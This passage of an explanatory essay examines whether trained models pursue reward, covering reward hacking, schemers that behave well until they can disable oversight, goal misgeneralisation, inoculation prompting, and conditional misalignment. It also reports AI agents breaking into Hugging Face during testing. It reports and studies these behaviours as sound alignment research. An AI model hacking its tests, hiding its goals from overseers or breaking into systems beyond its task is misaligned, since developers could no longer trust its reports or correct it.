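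Another mistake is to confuse the reward with the developers' intention. The company in the example wants working software, but its script rewards code that passes certain tests. A model may write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* explains that it is hard to prevent because people find it difficult to specify exactly which behaviours they want, and a learned approximation of their wishes may overlook side effects. Once the model has found the trick, "training wants the model to cheat" can be true as a statement about updates, even though the developers do not want it to cheat.

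### Turner's argument about reward

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained on reward does not necessarily want reward. At the time, many people who worried about AI assumed that it would. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A system can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

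Turner imagines someone training a robot to put trash in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. The robot has been processing information about trash and bins when the trainer presses the button, so the resulting update strengthens whatever steers it towards putting trash in bins. If the robot later learns that the button exists, a robot that cares about trash has a reason to leave it alone, because pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again and less inclined to deal with trash. Turner asks why anyone would expect the robot to start out thinking about reward, any more than they would expect it to start out thinking about blue walls if the room had them.

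Turner argues that selecting for models that get a lot of reward need not produce models that seek reward. He points to evolution, which selected for inclusive fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If a model gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the set of goals that fit the rewards given in training the "training-compatible goal set", and assumes that the trained agent learns one of them.

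Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner ends up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in practice. He points out that a person's learning process does not force them to cross the world for a very rewarding drug they have never tried. Similarly, training does not force a learner to take action C if it has never tried it.

The evolutionary comparison establishes less than the rest of the argument. It shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce a creature that pursues it, which is all Turner uses it for, but not how often it does. The argument about the robot's initial thoughts applies less well to a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of pages about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner wrote that he had not analysed this case. In 2023 he added that his essay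 concerned only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building a model of the environment.

### Can selection still favour reward-seeking?

Turner's red-object example depends on the reward and the goal always coinciding during training. Real tests have faults. Suppose that 2% of the programming tasks have a faulty test that rejects correct code, and that the model sometimes tries to solve the task and sometimes works out what the test will accept. Trying to solve the task succeeds 98% of the time, while aiming at the test always succeeds. Training then slightly favours aiming at the test. If the model does this in 1% of its attempts, the expected push is 0.0002, compared with 0.25 for action A. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take about 27,000 average updates for this approach to grow from 1% to half of attempts. Better tests would slow this growth,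 and a model that already thought a great deal about tests would reach half sooner.

If the tests were perfect, the starting point would matter even more. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two options both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead. For example, if the model tries to solve the task in 30% of attempts and aims at the test in 10%, and these attempts always succeed while all others fail, the expected pushes on the two logits are 0.18 and 0.06. In the standard equation for natural selection, two equally fit types would keep their ratio of three to one. The proof assumes fixed options, each with its own logit, so it is only a rough guide to a real network. But it suggests that disagreement over whether training produces reward-seekers is partly about what the model is like before the rewards begin.

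A contributor to the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* raises a different objection, that even a model-free method can produce a network that keeps track of reward itself. A simple network trained to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, learns to pull the left lever. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left one until further training corrects it. A second network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and the levers are swapped repeatedly during its training. With its parameters frozen, this network tries the wrong lever a few times after a swap and then switches. The contributor concludes that a training method with no concept of reward has produced a network that pursues reward.

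This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a network can't pursue reward because its training method merely reinforces behavior. But it doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so the network never has to choose between doing the task and getting the reward.

Another contributor mentions systems that use a reward score while they are running. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes several answers, and the system returns the one that gets the highest reward from a separate scoring model. The whole system searches for reward, but the language model inside it may not.

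Evolution may be a poor comparison for training. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that guides an agent's learning from the states the agent acts to bring about. After training, a model only acts, whereas people learn and act at the same time. On this account, people are born with very few goals and learn the rest from feedback during their lives, so childhood would be a better comparison for training than evolution is. Tooby and Cosmides would dispute that so few goals are inborn. Either way, people end up wanting particular things, such as food or company, and Turner grants that some people also want the pleasure these things bring for its own sake.

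The dispute matters in practice because developers must protect the scoring system from a capable model if that model wants its reward. If it wants only to write good code, it has no motive to tamper with the scoring, but scoring mistakes still matter because they shape what it learns.

### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to work out which motives training is likely to produce. Mallen restated it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The framework treats an AI's behaviour as caused by "cognitive patterns", meaning bits of processing that lead the AI to choose some actions over others. One then asks which patterns cause the actions in training that most help those same patterns stay influential once people are using the AI.

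Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard:

- **Fitness-seekers** want that influence for its own sake, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and want influence as a means to it.
- **Kludges** want a collection of things that happened to go with success in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers into the code.

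A jewel beetle that mounts a bottle is a kludge in this sense, because it responds to colour and gloss. A man who donated sperm at every opportunity in order to have descendants would be a fitness-seeker.

The best patterns of each kind produce the same behaviour in training, including reward hacking wherever that increases reward. Mallen therefore complains that people who see a model hack its reward often fail to ask why it did so. A kludge that hard-codes test answers has no particular reason to do anything more ambitious. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as it became more capable, and a schemer might behave well until it could disable human oversight.

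The behavioural selection model treats the cognitive pattern as the agent, much as Dawkins treated the gene. Asking what gets a pattern selected is like asking Dennett's question, "who benefits?", and has the same weakness when several answers fit. Identical behaviour earns identical reward, so we can use the model to list the candidates but need further assumptions to rank them. We also have to assume that the pattern occurs in training, because a perfect schemer that never occurs can't be selected, just like action C.

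Unlike a gene, a cognitive pattern can involve foresight. A plant can't prepare for drought if its ancestors never faced one, but a schemer, if one arises, would understand that it is being trained and behave in whatever way preserves its goal. The model would then have foresight even though the training process still has none. Reasoning about what training "wants" without considering what the model knows about training would miss this possibility.

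In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders tries to rank some of the candidates. An episode is one scored attempt at a task. Anders thinks reinforcement learning most likely produces models that care about reward within the current episode, especially if several models train together or training continues while people use the model. Models that care about reward beyond the episode might come from what the network learned before reinforcement learning began, and might survive if the pressure against them is weak. They might also protect their goals by deliberately scoring well. Anders considers this moderately likely, and adds that developers' habits could favour such models. Developers who discard every version that visibly misbehaves are also selecting, and a model that hides its goal would pass.

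These are judgements, and Anders says the answer isn't obvious. Mallen thinks the behavioural selection model is useful mainly for the short to medium term, and regrets not stressing earlier what it leaves out. For example, a model might change its motives by reflecting on them, and Mallen says this could turn out to be the main influence on them. He also notes that much of what people want comes from culture, not from selection among their ancestors, and expects something similar of AI systems once they can remember more, communicate with one another and influence their own learning.

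## What "the model wants X" means, and experiments that separate it from what training rewards

The engineer whose company is training a model to write code might say that the model wants code that passes the tests. If she means only that training rewarded passing, she can check the training records. If she means something about the model itself, she is predicting that it will keep trying to pass the tests when circumstances change, and will find another route if someone blocks the old one. For example, the company might hide the tests from a model that had been copying the expected answers out of them. If the model wants to pass, it should solve the problem properly or go looking for the tests, whereas a model with only a habit of copying will have nothing to copy.

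Saying that a model wants something doesn't imply that it feels anything, and the claim needn't hold in every situation. Someone who wants coffee at breakfast may refuse it at midnight. But the engineer should say roughly where she expects the tendency to hold, because otherwise she can dismiss any counterexample as an exception. She also has to allow for lack of skill, since a model that attempts harder tests and fails may still want to pass just as much.

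### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that later pursued something other than what had earned their reward. The agents were small networks that played simple video games. They are far less capable than current language models, but experimenters can easily change one thing at a time in their surroundings.

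In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies competently.

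They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from reward hacking because the reward worked as intended, and the agent got it for reaching the coin. Anyone who assumed the agent wanted what it was rewarded for would have expected it to go for the coin.

Simply counting coins could have hidden the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. The difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it, so theirs may have been weakly attracted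 to the coin.

The description "It wants to reach the end of the level" was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The training method uses two learned functions. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference, even though the reward was for reaching the coin. In a typical level with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall. A researcher who inferred the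 agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop there, but the actor kept moving right.

In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had. Like a beetle trying to mate with a bottle, the agent was responding to a cue that had accompanied success in the past.

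A little variety in training can change the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin picks it up by accident in 55% of the randomized levels and always gets it in the others, it collects 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 99.1% of the available reward. The remaining 0.9% was apparently enough to change the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, and the trained agent then found it anywhere in a level.

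Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. But when they let the cheese appear in a larger region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Telling a goal from a memorised route

An agent that fails to reach the coin might be pursuing another goal, or might have memorised a route that no longer works. Langosco and colleagues give a mathematical test for distinguishing these cases, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. One writes down many possible goals *R*, gives each a prior probability *η*(*R*), and works out how probable the observed path *τ* would be for an agent pursuing that goal. The overall probability of the path for an agent is then

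*p*(*τ* | agent) = sum over all goals *R* of *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

The same calculation applies to "devices", which follow a rule without aiming at anything. If the path is more probable for an agent than for a device, and the agent earns little reward in the new circumstances, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal. This resembles Dennett's test for whether something should be treated as an agent.

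Langosco and colleagues applied the test to simple paths on a grid, where they could do the calculation exactly. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path.

| Behaviour on the grid | −log probability for an agent | −log probability for a device | Probability that it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
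| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Gets lost when it starts somewhere else | 72 | 69 | 7% |

The agent with the wrong goal passes as easily as the one with the right goal, as it should. The last agent, which had memorised a sequence of moves, fails. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical when the agent's surroundings are large and complicated, and that useful prior probabilities for goals are generally hard to choose. Researchers studying a language model therefore usually have to change its circumstances and observe what it does.

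### The same answers under different instructions

In CoinRun, researchers changed the agent's surroundings after training. In 2025, two groups working on language models changed the instructions during training but kept the answers the same. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. This method uses no reward, but it has a similar effect because each update makes the given answer more probable.

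Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on these, learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. They then trained GPT-4.1 on the same answers, but added an instruction to every question saying that the model always speaks in Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, this model almost never spoke Spanish, though it often still used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish without capitals.

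Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The softmax formula for reinforcement learning illustrates this, because supervised fine-tuning raises the logit of the given answer by *η*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the answer's current probability. Suppose a model choosing between two languages would use Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. Training then raises the logit for Spanish by 0.99*η* without the instruction and 0.05*η* with it, about a twentieth as much.

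Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that returned the value expected by the visible test but failed on other inputs. When every training prompt asked for this kind of code, the model later hacked less and solved more problems than one trained without such a request. With two of the four requests they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, although every solution it had trained on was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned from the hacks how to follow instructions and write valid code.

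The content of the request matters. Instructions unrelated to hacking, such as not to write in a particular programming language, worked much worse. Small changes of wording also mattered in another experiment, where the model learned to agree with users about maths. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later, but telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct had much less effect.

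Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases, as the explanation from surprise would predict. But none of the requests made the Qwen model hack before training, and they still protected against hacking. Perhaps the model learned to follow them early in training, after which the hacks became unsurprising. That would fit the explanation, but it needs to be tested separately.

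### Misconduct that depends on the prompt

Unwanted learning is more serious when it extends beyond the training examples. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that models trained to write insecure code also became more likely to do things like promote anti-human views, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues reproduced it with insecure code, with a set of reward hacks, and even with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

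In all three cases, the misconduct was much rarer when the training prompts described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Models trained this way still showed the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code, when they were later run without that prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that the examples imply bad intent, so training on them normally shifts the model away from its usual helpful character. In their account, the prompt already explains the bad intent, which makes the shift unnecessary.

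Later work shows why it would be a mistake to conclude that inoculation had removed any want to do harm. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models gave misaligned answers when they received certain other system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), some of which were harmless. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that telling an inoculated model it writes insecure code could bring out the wider misconduct, although this sentence had not appeared in training and didn't ask for anything malicious.

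*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a learned trigger, because putting the phrase or a close paraphrase back can reactivate the misconduct. The paper proposes training the model to give the same answers with the phrase as it gives without it, and compares this with four other training methods on three models and three harmful datasets.

An inoculated model behaves well under some prompts and badly under others, and nobody has a complete list of either, so neither "it wants to do harm" nor "it doesn't want to do harm" describes it well. Testing such a model with one prompt is no more informative than testing the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

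### Honest answers that taught a model to hack

Inoculation means asking the model for the unwanted behaviour during training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Ariana Azarbal and a colleague, mentored by Alex Turner, 2025) describes the effect of removing such a request.

Azarbal and her colleague gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write code that treated the faulty test as a special case, which counts as a hack. In a system prompt, they urged it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers. They generated ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, using an AI judge to sort them. Azarbal also read many of the answers and caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers with the reasoning that preceded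 them.

They then trained the model on these answers in two ways. When they kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, the model hacked less afterwards, as one would expect. When they removed the prompt, it hacked more than before training, on new problems of the same kind. It hacked nearly as much as a model trained on nothing but hacks with the prompt left in. (As a commenter pointed out, that is a somewhat generous comparison, because leaving the prompt in teaches a model to hack when asked.)

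Training had favoured only honest answers, so anyone predicting from what it favoured would have expected less hacking. The reasoning texts probably explain the result. Half of the 146 mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Without the prompt, the model was learning to think about passing faulty tests when nobody had raised the subject.

Training on the same 146 answers without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. For a model that already reasons about hacking, the honest endings may matter more than the rest of the answer. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Since the data came from GPT-4o-mini, this suggests the effect isn't just a hidden signal that only the same model could pick up. Azarbal and her colleague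 found the effect in only one kind of task, and they don't think it explains why leading models hack today.

In the comments on the post, Turner counts the experiment as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another commenter replies that it shows only that training on written reasoning directly makes that kind of reasoning more common, since the reasoning is part of the output. Training may not also strengthen the hidden computation that produced an answer, because a network might find an easier way to produce the same words. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help separate the two claims, and Azarbal agrees that this would be worth doing.

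### Motives that agents write down

When a model reasons in writing, reading that reasoning seems a quicker way to learn what it wants. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, used an AI to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack. The AI found that 97 showed interest in the program they expected to score their work, and judged that understanding or reaching this program was the main motive of about 60.

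These figures are only as reliable as the classification, which Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check in detail. They often found it unclear whether an agent wanted information about the scorer or solutions to the tasks. They also warn that the AI they used for their analysis, which was one of the two models involved in the attack, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

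There is some reason to think the agents weren't writing their reasoning to impress a reader. They seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it, and OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning because doing so would teach models to make it look good. But even reasoning that isn't written to impress a reader can misdescribe what an agent does next. In one of the 146 honest answers, GPT-4o-mini noted that the tests sometimes expected the first of three numbers even when it wasn't the largest, and wrote that it would return the first number in certain cases. It then wrote a function that correctly returned the largest.

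Such a text is still some evidence, since training on texts like it made models hack more. It is best to treat a written motive as a hypothesis and test it by changing the circumstances. If an agent says it is breaking into a system to find out how the scorer works, one could give a fresh copy the scorer's code at the start. If the copy still broke in, it would probably have some other reason.

### The network and the characters it plays

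When a language model says it wants something, the one who wants it may be a character in the text the model is producing. Tan and colleagues trained one small network to answer in capital letters when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". (These are not the Alice and Bob who answered or refused questions in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment.) We can say that Bob tends to speak Spanish, but if asked whether the network wants to, the only good answer is that it speaks Spanish when playing Bob.

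The network had learned what each name implied, and this affected later training. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt that relied on such an association worked only after the network had learned it. A character's name can therefore have the same effect as a full description of its behaviour.

It is easiest to mistake a character's wants for the network's when the character is dramatic. If a user tells a model that it is a malicious, evil assistant and it answers maliciously, this mainly shows that the model follows instructions. *Conditional misalignment* makes this point about its own tests, noting that this prompt both repeats the training phrase and openly asks for malice. Bad answers under a harmless prompt are better evidence that training changed something beyond that one character, especially if the original GPT-4.1 answers well under the same prompt.

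So we can reasonably attribute a tendency to the network if the tendency persists when the character changes. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the habit of writing insecure code came closer to meeting this standard than the malice did, because the habit continued without the inoculation prompt. But a few prompts cover only a small sample of the characters a network can play.

The distinction matters in practice because it affects the remedy. If a character with access to a company's computers deletes the files, the damage is the same whoever wanted it, but if only that character has the tendency, developers can try to keep the model from playing it. If the tendency turns up in every character, a new system prompt won't be enough, and they would have to change the network itself.

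### What attributing a want can predict

Talking about what models want can go wrong in many ways, but if we described only what training rewarded, we would lose some successful predictions. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent ignore a few coins and supposed that it wanted to go right could have predicted that it would run through a wall. Knowing only that the reward went to the coin wouldn't have been enough. Similarly, if we suppose that an agent wants keys, we can predict that it will collect useless ones, even though no key ever earned it any reward.

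A full description of the network's parameters and surroundings would in principle predict all of this too, but nobody can yet derive such predictions by hand from the parameters of a large model. "It wants to go right" is a much shorter description that people can use to make the same predictions. The attribution is useful only if the speaker commits to it before seeing the result. Otherwise it only redescribes the result, like saying that a sterile plant tolerates its sterility.

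Three hypotheses about the company's coding model might fit the training records equally well, because correct code and copied answers both passed every test. Two changes would help separate the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | One visible test is wrong | The tests are hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model wants working code | Writes correct code and fails the test | Writes correct code |
| The model wants to pass the tests | Makes a special case of the wrong test | Writes correct code or searches for the tests |
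| The model copies visible answers from habit | Makes a special case of the wrong test | Has nothing to copy and does badly |

The engineer needs both changes, because the faulty test doesn't distinguish a model that wants to pass from one that copies by habit, and hiding the tests may not distinguish a model that wants to pass from one that wants working code. She would also have to repeat both experiments under different system prompts. If the model wrote special cases under one prompt but not under another, she would do better to report which prompts lead to which behaviour than to attribute a single want to it.
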